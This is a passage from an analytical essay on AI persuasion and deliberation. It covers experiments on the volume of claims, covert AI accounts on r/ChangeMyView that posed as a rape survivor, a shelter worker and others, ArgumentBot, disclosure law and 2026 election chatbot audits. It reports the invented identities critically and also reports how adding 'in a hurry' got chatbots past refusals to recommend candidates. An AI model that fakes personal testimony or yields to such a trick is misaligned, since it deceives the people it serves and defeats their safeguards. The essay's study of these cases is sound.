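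This is a good argument if listeners weighed the facts, but the 2026 experiments give some reason to doubt that they did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners sorting good evidence from bad should have discounted at least some of the false claims. Few people could check a statistic about hospital waiting times in the middle of a chat, and it can be reasonable to believe a partner who seems well informed. But then trust changes their minds, and they had little basis for trust in these conversations.

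Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why making more claims persuades people more, but they can't distinguish among them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Supporters of deliberation could welcome the first two explanations, since in both people respond to what the claims say, but not the third, in which people respond to how many there are.

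The follow-up survey is slight evidence against that last explanation. Attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the AI's effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. But the human effects had nearly disappeared by then, so there was little left to compare. A more direct test would give some listeners only the AI's two or three best claims, or ask people a week later which reasons had changed their minds. If two or three claims worked as well as 37, or if people could still name and defend their reasons, the optimistic reading would be much more plausible.

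Even on that reading, the volume causes a problem. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims means one about every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spends typing. At two minutes each, checking them all would take an hour and a quarter. So the listener can inspect and reject any single claim, but not check the whole case. A human opponent who joined the conversation would have the same problem, with time for perhaps 50 words per reply. Debaters call it a "Gish gallop" when a speaker makes more points than anyone could answer in the time available. The points are usually weak, but the tactic would work with good ones too.

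A participant has a duty to give reasons that others can check and answer, and can fail in that duty by giving too many. Grice's maxim of quantity also rules out saying too much. The volume of claims looks like a more basic fault than the false claims themselves, though a less obvious one. It accounts for much of the persuasion and also keeps people from catching the errors.

The private setting makes this worse because nobody is there to argue the other side. Adding a rival AI would restore balance but leave the listener with 74 claims to check instead of 37. It would also give a lot of power to the companies that build the models, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, because they could decide which positions their systems will argue for.

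The amount of harm depends on how many people have such conversations. The researchers paid their listeners to take part, and outside an experiment it is much harder to get someone to discuss tax policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes. Simon thinks it is difficult to get people's attention but easy to persuade them once you have it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. That is a reason to worry less for now, but it doesn't settle what an AI should be allowed to do once it has someone's attention.

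### A limit on length and speed

If the volume of an AI's writing is a fault, one remedy is to limit it, and the experiment with the constrained AI was in effect a small trial of such a rule. Public meetings already limit speaking time, as Climate Assembly UK did by giving advocates five-minute slots. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, while the coached debaters wrote fewer than 300. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Habermas's condition that everyone should have an equal voice.

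The main drawback of a limit would be lost information. Listeners' own reports are a poor guide to how much they would lose. They said they learned less from the constrained AI, but in the same experiments, a feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. A word limit leaves listeners with less to check, while a delay gives them time to think, though many would probably spend it looking at something else. Listeners also rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one, so a speed limit without a label could make it easier for an AI to pass as a person.

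These numerical limits suit a contest between persuaders, where it seems fair to hold both sides to the same pace, but they have little to do with how much listeners can handle. The constrained AI still made about a dozen claims per conversation, more than most people would look up, and some could be false. A limit on volume would have to supplement a duty to be accurate.

Even under equal limits within each conversation, an AI can have more influence overall than a debater, because a campaign could run it in 100,000 conversations at once while a debater can talk to only one person at a time. This matters little in a town meeting or a moderated forum, where everybody gets the same contribution and opponents can answer it. It matters a great deal for a campaign's private messages, where the number of conversations may need a limit more than their length does. Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign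 rules to include limits on political outreach.

The rule seems fair in a shared discussion but too weak for private persuasion. In a forum, an AI participant could have the same word limit as everyone else, put its best two or three claims first with a source for each, and say more only when asked. Someone who asks for ten more facts has chosen to read them, unlike someone who receives them unasked. The campaign behind the AI could hardly complain of unequal treatment, since its human speakers would have the same limit. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test such a rule, but their result suggests that an AI following it would do about as well as a very good debater.

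## Participant: hidden accounts on Reddit and a labeled bot in a chatroom

AI persuasion should be less worrying in a public forum than in a private chat, because anyone who reads the AI's argument can answer it. But how people answer depends partly on who they think is speaking. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, without telling the users or the moderators. In 2024, another team at the same university tested ArgumentBot, which added arguments to small group chats and told some of the groups it was an AI.

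People post their opinions on r/ChangeMyView to have them challenged. A poster might argue that schools should pay teachers more in hard-to-staff subjects, and every direct reply must dispute some part of that view. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". Deltas give researchers a public record of which comments persuaded someone.

The Zurich team's anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the accounts worked. Software skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the first, the language models saw only the post. In the second, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. In every condition,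 the system drafted 16 replies, an AI judge chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after waiting at least ten minutes. A researcher read every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

### Invented lives

Some of the discussions were trivial, such as one in which an account defended Costco's chicken, while others were about rape, race and religion. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the people the accounts had pretended to be, including a trauma counselor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a comment in which one account wrote, "I'm a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape," and gave his age at the time as 15 and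 the woman's as 22.

Such cases were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. In 42.9% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past as an immigrant. By a separate measure, 64.7% appealed to personal experience. Only 3.9% cited formal credentials. An AI model did the labeling, and the second measure may be looser than the first, but even 42.9% is more than 650 comments.

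Human commenters seem to do this much less. In the earlier studies that Jaidka and Ahmed use for comparison, most human counterarguments on the forum cited neither experience nor outside sources as authority. Those comments came from other threads, so the comparison is rough. The tournament may explain part of the difference, if the AI judge found drafts with a personal story more convincing.

In its prompt for guessing a poster's characteristics, the team also falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

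### What the deltas measured

According to the draft, 18% of the personalized comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of those based only on the post, 9% of those from the model trained on past winners, and about 3% of human comments. Guessing the poster's characteristics made almost no difference, which fits the small effect of tailoring in the British experiments on persuasion.

These results probably don't show that the AI was six times as persuasive as people. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team analyzed only 478 because it dropped posts that users later deleted. People who leave a post up may be more willing to award a delta. The 3% rate for people also covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. The team partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments, and the personalized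 condition still did better than about 99% of them.

It's harder to say why the comments earned deltas. Someone who awarded one to an account posing as a rape survivor might not have awarded it for the same argument without that claim. Comparing the delta rates of comments with and without invented personal details would help, though the two groups probably also differ in topic.

The draft also reports that no user raised concerns about AI during the experiment and presents this as a sign of how well such accounts could blend in. This is weak evidence. Reddit had already removed many of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, and only 13 of more than 30 were still active when the moderators published their list. The moderators also felt they had to explain that discussing the fake accounts would not break Rule 3, so the forum's rules may have discouraged people from voicing suspicions.

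### Moderators, Reddit and the university

The researchers told the moderators about the project in March 2025, after they had finished it, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The moderators said they would have refused permission. They also complained that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" that the university's ethics commission had authorized to personalized ones without consulting the commission again. The university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that suppressing publication was not justified because the risks were minimal and the project's insights were important.

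Reddit responded more harshly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologized, gave up on publishing and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

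The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not act on it, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*.

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. That defense doesn't answer the complaint about false identities. A researcher read each comment before it was posted and still approved the one from the invented survivor, so the researchers were apparently checking for dangerous opinions but not for false claims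 about the speaker.

Hidden accounts can also harm the forum itself. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Real survivors who post there may now face more suspicion.

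### Testimony without a witness

One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report saw no problem, arguing that the effect comes from the words and that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. The reader is right about many arguments. In the discussion of teachers' pay, which the draft reproduces, one person replied that paying physics teachers more than English teachers would cause resentment. The poster can judge whether that is plausible from schools they know. If an AI had written the reply, it would have misled the poster about who was speaking but still given them a reason worth considering.

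Testimony, however, depends on the speaker's experience. Another account wrote "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand" to support its claim that a "men vs women" narrative hurts the most vulnerable people. This is evidence only if somebody worked at a shelter and saw something there. Nobody did, so a reader who learns the truth can no longer treat it as evidence. Readers can normally assume that a pseudonym belongs to a real person, even if they don't know who it is.

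The shelter comment failed in two separate ways, by concealing that an AI wrote it and by offering no real evidence. An "AI" label would have ended the concealment without supplying any evidence, while a hidden AI that offered only checkable arguments would have given real reasons but still concealed what it was.

Invented testimony also defeats the purpose of giving reasons, because it is unusually hard to challenge. Readers can't check a stranger's memories the way they can check a statistic, and decent people hesitate to question someone who says he was raped.

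An AI system can present a survivor's experience honestly by quoting a published account and saying where it comes from. An invented survivor may resemble many actual ones, because the models learned from what real people have written. But without a source, neither the reader nor the researchers can tell a typical experience from a stereotype.

The account that posed as a Black man gave its criticism of Black Lives Matter extra weight, because he seemed to be speaking against his own side. It also gave readers false evidence about what Black people think. One such account hardly changes readers' impression of a group, but a campaign with thousands could make a rare opinion within the group look common.

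Kasirzadeh and Gabriel left open what sincerity could mean for a machine, but invented testimony is an easier case. Even if a language model has opinions, it has never been 15, so any memory it claims from that age is false.

### A bot that adds what is missing

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) gave an AI the much narrower job of raising arguments that a discussion had missed. They asked 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society about the use of AI in healthcare and turned the answers into a list of arguments for and against. Groups of four or five people recruited in Britain then spent ten minutes discussing online whether healthcare should use AI. At minutes 2, 5 and 8, a language model compared the conversation with the list and picked a random argument that nobody had mentioned. A bot called ArgumentBot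 posted it as a question with a one-sentence explanation, without asking anyone to respond. One post asked "Have you considered reliability?" and explained that human limitations don't affect an AI's performance.

The first experiment had 1,786 people and the second 2,611. Some groups had no bot, and the others had one named "Alex", shown with either the name alone or the name and a label in brackets. The table compares each version with the groups that had no bot, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. Asterisks mark differences too large to attribute to chance.

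| Name in the chat | Arguments each person mentioned, Study 1 | Arguments each person mentioned, Study 2 | How representative the discussion felt, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | +0.16* | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Alex (Moderator) | +0.33* | +0.23* | −0.19* |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | +0.06 | −0.15* |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | +0.15* | −0.19* |

The bot led people to mention more arguments in both experiments when it acted as a moderator, but only in the first when it acted as an ordinary participant. In the second experiment, groups mentioned an average of 15.4 different arguments without a bot, 17.4 with the moderator and 16.6 with the AI moderator. These counts exclude the bot's own messages but include arguments that people repeated after the bot had raised them. The bot posted three arguments per discussion, so a gain of one or two could mean only that the group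 picked up some of those. That would still be useful, but it's a more modest result than prompting people to think of new arguments themselves.

People also noticed the bot when it was just called "Alex." In the second experiment, people in this condition reported a larger increase in unfamiliar arguments than those in any other condition, but they mentioned no more arguments than people without a bot. Perhaps people saw a moderator's suggestion as something to discuss but treated one from "Alex" as just another opinion. However, the software highlighted the moderator's messages in orange but not Alex's, so the color could explain some of the difference.

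Adding "AI" to the label made no statistically significant difference in either role. Vuk and colleagues conclude that disclosure need not make such a bot less effective. The moderator's effect was 0.23 without the AI label and 0.15 with it, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. The better evidence for their conclusion is that the moderator labeled as AI still outperformed having no bot. The topic made this a fairly demanding test, since people might have distrusted an AI that told them how reliable AI is in healthcare.

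The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people with any version of it also felt that group members had less opportunity to contribute, though the first experiment found no such effect. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments interrupted the conversation, and that a list of mainstream expert arguments may have left people with fringe views feeling less represented. It is also possible that groups told three times in ten minutes what they had overlooked concluded that their discussion was incomplete, in which case the lower ratings would partly be a sign that the bot was working. The ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but interruptions would be a reason to improve the bot, while a group's awareness of what it had missed would not.

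### Whether ArgumentBot is a participant

ArgumentBot contributes arguments to a discussion, as participants do, but it has no position. Its list includes the claims that AI can make diagnoses more accurate and that AI can increase the risk of misdiagnosis. Which one a group hears depends on what its members have already said and on a random draw. A person who asserted each claim to a different group, without mentioning the other, would look insincere. The bot also never answers objections, so it doesn't meet Habermas's requirement that a speaker be ready to give reasons on request.

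The labeled chatroom bot makes more sense as an information provider that posts a little at a time than as a participant. People rely on it to notice what is missing from the discussion, and they can't easily tell whether it has done so fairly. Its main duty is therefore balance, and most of the responsibility falls on whoever writes the list of points it posts. It should also give evidence for its factual claims, but it didn't. When it told one group that AI is good at spotting rare symptoms that humans might miss, someone replied "exactly ai will have much larger databases" and the discussion moved on without any evidence for the claim.

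On this view, even the label "Alex (AI Participant)" is slightly misleading. Alex is an AI, but "participant" suggests a speaker with a side, and Alex will supply any argument on the list. "AI moderator" is closer, though a moderator usually keeps order too. A short note would be better: "This is an AI. It adds arguments from a list that researchers compiled from a survey of experts." People could then ask which experts were surveyed.

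Two of the four labels also hid from participants that Alex was an AI. However, the participants had signed up for a research study, and Alex did not invent a life story. Someone who later learned the truth could still use the point about rare symptoms if it was correct.

### An AI that leaves the arguing to people

ArgumentBot is built on the assumption that an unmentioned argument deserves a hearing even if nobody in the room believes it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, took a different approach. Their AI talked privately with each person for seven minutes, and then groups of three discussed a policy without it. The researchers instructed it to help users state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. They also told it not to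 persuade anyone or "manufacture counterarguments simply to challenge the user".

Despite the last rule, the same instructions allowed the AI to raise one competing consideration when that would help, but not a series of objections, because those might make users defensive. Unlike ArgumentBot, the AI had to respond to what the person had said.

In the experiment, 1,173 American participants in 391 groups discussed work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by the police, or federal funding for public broadcasting. Some prepared with the AI, some answered similar questions in writing on their own, and some watched an unrelated video. A language model scored the discussions for qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that prepared with the AI scored above the median group that watched the video,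 while writing alone brought no detectable improvement.

One weakness is that Gemma 4 was both the reflection partner and the judge. People may have picked up habits of phrasing from the AI that the judge then scored higher. Li and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with those from a second Google model and with human ratings of 108 messages, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

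A private conversation with an AI about politics could also steer people's views. During the preparation, 30% of people who talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, ratings in all three groups had moved by about the same amount and in the same direction. The AI seems to have brought forward changes of mind that the discussion would have caused anyway.

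The AI helped groups whose members disagreed. It made no detectable difference in groups that started without opposing views, though there were only 88 of these across the three conditions. Something like ArgumentBot would be most useful in these groups, because nobody else is likely to raise the other side. Unlike testimony, which needs a person to vouch for it, an argument can be good even if no one present holds it.

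### Disclosure duties in force

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, whatever a system's risk category, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nothing about the Reddit accounts made it obvious that an AI was involved, so a company that ran the same system in the EU today would probably have to disclose it.

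Article 50 also has a rule for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The Zurich team reviewed every comment, so a campaign that did the same and took responsibility for the text might try to rely on this exemption. The separate duty about direct interaction would still apply.

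The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is older and narrower. It makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only if the user means to deceive them about the content of a message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. A clear and conspicuous disclosure removes liability. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", according to Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). The law would not have covered the Reddit accounts, because they were selling nothing and do not seem to have been seeking votes. Their operators could also have argued that human review made the posts partly a person's work. The legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), a bill to amend the law, stalled in committee in August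 2025.

Neither law distinguishes between arguing, informing and summarizing. According to Houthoff's *AI Act*, Article 50 imposes duties in four situations, such as running a chatbot or publishing AI-generated text. California's test comes closer to singling out participants, because it depends on an intention to influence people, but it excludes almost all political argument that isn't about an election. A label could satisfy Article 50 by identifying a system as AI without disclosing which side it was on or who was paying for it.

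Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules are not enough, because AI systems can also make themselves seem credible in ways that a label doesn't correct. A label would help a good deal with first-person stories, but much less with stories the AI attributes to others. Few people would believe a declared AI that said it had worked at a shelter. But a campaign's bot could say it was an AI and then write that a nurse at the local hospital had told the campaign she was quitting over the new policy. If the nurse didn't exist, the bot would still have met both disclosure requirements, and voters would have little reason to doubt her just because a machine had passed on her story.

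## Information provider: chatbots and voter guides in the 2026 US midterms

A voter who asks a chatbot what will be on the ballot usually reads the answer alone, whereas ArgumentBot posted its arguments in a group chat, where anyone could object to them. Several organizations tested chatbots' answers to such questions before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, and the failure rates in their reports and in the press ranged from 0% to 48%.

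It isn't clear how many voters rely on chatbots. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. In a poll described in the newsletter Anchor Change, 9% of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Some people may not count reading the AI summary above their search results as using AI, which could explain part of the gap.

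### What the 48% counts

For the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, and analyzed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. In 48% of the guides, the chatbot did not say which congressional district the address was in, although every voter had a House race on the ballot. About 41% of the guides named the right district and 11% named a wrong one, so the guides that named a district were wrong 22% of the time.

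Some coverage missed the distinction. For example, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes chatbots as "getting basic information wrong at rates as high as 48 percent".

The distinction also changes which chatbots look good. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named a wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Whether that is better for the voter depends on whether the guide says it can't tell which district they live in, which gives them something to look up, or skips the House race without saying so.

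### Why the error rates differ

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarizes a larger study, which the Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), whose founder wrote the summary. The researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI platforms, covering 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

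Two other groups had done similar tests earlier in the year. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models about voting rules in ten states. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers only ChatGPT and Google's AI, mainly in three states.

| Study | Answers collected | Task | What counted as a failure | Rate |
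|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul and Duncan | Published in October | Make a voter guide for an address | Wrong congressional district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| Gardner | October | Answer common questions about how to vote | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June | Answer questions about state voting rules, in English | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
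| States United Democracy Center | January and February | Answer basic election questions | A factual claim that official sources showed to be wrong | 0% |

The table is not evidence of a decline from February to October, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Matching an address to a district requires a precise map, unlike explaining how to register. Differences in scoring matter at least as much. De la Fuente and colleagues' 12% would rise to 29% if it included answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed. They also chose states with recent rule changes, where models were especially likely to be out of date.

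The choice of chatbots may also explain much of the difference between the studies' results. In the IFPG study, about 75% of the clear errors came from two of the seven platforms, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. A third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a tenth of ChatGPT's. The study that found no errors didn't test Claude or Copilot.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the IFPG researchers had used its API, a connection for software developers, where some safeguards may not have been active. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports both this objection and IFPG's reply that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar. Most of de la Fuente and colleagues' data also came through APIs.

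Some evidence suggests that AI answers about elections have become more accurate. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, an expert test from 2024, most testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate, including one that told Californians they could vote by text message. An earlier round of States United's own test, from autumn 2025, is a better comparison, though the second round covered fewer states. In that earlier round, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained errors.

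### False facts and missing candidates

False statements breach the duty of accuracy, which applies in every role. ChatGPT said Missouri had a Senate race in 2026, but it didn't. Claude listed a Senate race in Wyoming between two people who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

Some errors do much more damage than others, depending on what they lead voters to do. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it could have lost the chance to vote. All six models in the June test, in English or Spanish, gave Pennsylvanians the false answer that a missing or incorrect date on the outer envelope could by itself void a mail-in ballot, which a court had ruled out in 2025. A voter who believed that would probably date the envelope carefully. IFPG's lower figure, 5.9%, is therefore a better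 measure of harm than its headline figure, although it depends on the researchers' judgment about what could mislead people.

Leaving out candidates is mainly a failure of balance. States United found no false statements, but ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9% of the questions about governors' races. The test took place while candidates were still filing, and Arizona alone had at least nine declared candidates for governor. But the omissions may not be random. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez of States United describes answers that name the Republican and the Democrat but leave out third-party candidates, "so the voter thinks these are the [only] two people running."

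These answers could have named all nine candidates in one line and let voters choose whom to read about, even if few would want to read about all nine. Voters will see any omitted names on the official ballot, but by then they are in the booth and have no time to learn about those candidates.

One failure can also cause another, as when Google's AI Mode placed an address from Maryland's 4th district in the 5th and so left the voter's own House race out of the guide. It also listed Steny Hoyer as a candidate in the 5th, although he had announced his retirement in January.

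The companies mostly replied to the Post by describing their safeguards. Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, and OpenAI added that it fixes problems when it learns of them. Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused the voter guides. Only Amazon addressed why the safeguards had failed. Fixing errors after they are reported also works better for a newspaper that checks 3,000 guides than for a voter who doesn't know the guide is wrong.

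### Sources that voters can't judge

An information provider should give evidence for its factual claims, and a link to an unreliable page is poor evidence. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it copied the error from myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who told the Post "I'm just a guy with a laptop," has since corrected the page.

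Weak sources can mislead people as well as machines. In October, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), the firm had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 midterm races, and major poll aggregators, including the New York Times, had also used its numbers. Once the fraud came out, one aggregator removed 17 polls from its public averages, but nobody can make the same correction to chatbot answers that voters have already read in private.

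Counting the types of source a chatbot cites does not measure this failure well. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models in the June test, although 95% of GPT-5.5's citations went to government pages and only 38% of Gemini's did. Citing nothing was a much clearer warning sign, since only about a third of the answers without citations were complete. A voter needs an official page that supports the particular claim they will act on. States United found almost no direct links to state election sites in answers about candidates, and ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for those answers.

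### Candidate lists for a voter in a hurry

NPR tested whether five chatbots would tell people whom to vote for in New York (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). It invented three voters: a liberal who cared about abortion rights, a conservative opposed to gun regulations, and an independent worried about the cost of living. All five chatbots declined at first, but NPR got around most of the refusals by adding that the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates, but none had given one to the independent. The IFPG researchers call refusals that give way like this "leaky refusals".

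How much a recommendation like this threatens neutrality depends on how the chatbot chose the names. Anthropic said Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. That is a fair defense if the chatbot only reports which candidates oppose gun regulations, because someone with the opposite view could use the same information. The defense fails if the chatbot also decides how much guns should matter compared with taxes, or leaves out a candidate who holds the same position. A voter who sees only a list of names can't tell which of these happened.

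The test found no sign that the chatbots favored a party, since the liberal and conservative personas both got lists. The independent's treatment is harder to explain. The chatbots may help people more readily when their politics are obvious, or the cost of living may be hard to match to a candidate because every candidate promises to reduce it. The test used only three personas in one state, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

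OpenAI replied that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. But the researchers did not need an elaborate trick, and many real voters are in a hurry, which weakens the objection. Anthropic said that requests for who or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a sample from late September. That share is small, but the sample ended more than five weeks before the election, and more people probably asked as it approached. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center says that if a company has a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time."

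### Different answers for different people

The three personas had different views, so their lists could differ without any error. It would be worse if voters got different facts because of who they were. A project at MIT is recording what major AI systems tell different people about elections. Chara Podimata, one of its leaders, told The New York Times that relatively little is known about how this information differs by demographics, political identity and place. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the team considers it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. But another leader, Adam Berinsky, already warns voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

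States United tried to test personalization with a Google account that had a history of visiting election-skeptic sites. Google changed the format of its answers before the researchers collected any from that account, so they couldn't separate the effect of the account from the effect of the change.

Variation by language, model price and question wording is easier to document. In the June test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones, mostly because the Spanish answers left out more. Cheaper models also tended to give less complete answers (Greenwood 2026, *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*), so people who don't pay for a subscription may get worse guidance. Wording mattered in questions about Utah, which asks mail voters for four digits of identification but will count a ballot without them if the signature matches.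 When asked directly about the rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. On three broader questions about voting by mail, they explained it in only 4 of 36.

Chatbots' descriptions of candidates can also change during a campaign. Fortune (2025) describes an earlier MIT study of the 2024 election, which found that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the candidate, chatbots became less likely to link Biden with almost every adjective except "incompetent". They became more likely to link Harris with "charismatic" and "strategic", and Donald Trump with "competent" and "trustworthy". The changes may just reflect the news, but two voters who asked a few weeks apart would have got different impressions of the same people.

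These differences matter for deliberation because people need some shared facts to find out what they disagree about. Suppose two neighbors are arguing over a new school, and one got a cost of $20 million from a chatbot while the other got $60 million from a different one. The first may conclude that the second doesn't care about children, and the second that the first doesn't care about taxes, when they would agree if they had the same figure. Members of a citizens' assembly avoid much of this because they all hear the same informants. A correction also reaches everyone who heard the mistake.

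Voters should get the same deadline, list of candidates and cost of the school whatever their politics. The answers don't have to be identical in other ways. A ballot should vary with the address, and an explanation can suit the reader's knowledge and language. Voters also don't all need to use the same model, and its mistakes would be harder to catch if they did.

### What people learn from chatbots

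The audits graded answers, but a bad answer does not always leave someone misinformed. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute measured what people believed after using a chatbot. It first surveyed 2,499 people just after the British general election of July 2024, and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice.

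Then they ran a randomized trial with 1,147 people. Participants rated how much they agreed with 16 statements, half of them true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an ordinary search engine, and then rated all the statements again. The topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

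Participants who did research with a chatbot or a search engine became more inclined to believe true statements and less inclined to believe false ones, and the effect was about the same with either tool. The gain was 0.26 on the study's statistical scale, and the difference between the two methods was 0.02. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users. In a second trial, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing views made no detectable difference to what people learned.

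The data don't quite support "as effectively". The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users could have learned anywhere from about a third less than searchers to about 50% more. However, American experiments by Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, had results similar to those of the British trial. People who used ChatGPT to research crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help and about as much as people who used Google.

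The trials and the audits can both be right. Much has been written about climate change and immigration, and the main facts change slowly. The models in the British trial couldn't search the web. That does little harm on those subjects, but it would make a model nearly useless for questions about a deadline that a state changed last month.

The audits also compare chatbots with a perfect answer, while the trials compare them with what people find by themselves. A voter in Burke County who used a search engine might also have reached myvotega.com. The trials measure average learning, which can hide rare but serious harm. If 94 voters in 100 learned something useful and six got the wrong deadline, average knowledge would go up even though some of the six missed their chance to vote.

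A trial closer to the audits would assign voters to a chatbot or a search engine and check whether they could name their district, candidates and deadlines. If the chatbot group did as well as the search group, the audits would mainly show that election information is hard to find by any method. If it did worse, the British result would apply only to well-documented issues.

### Refusals and lists of links

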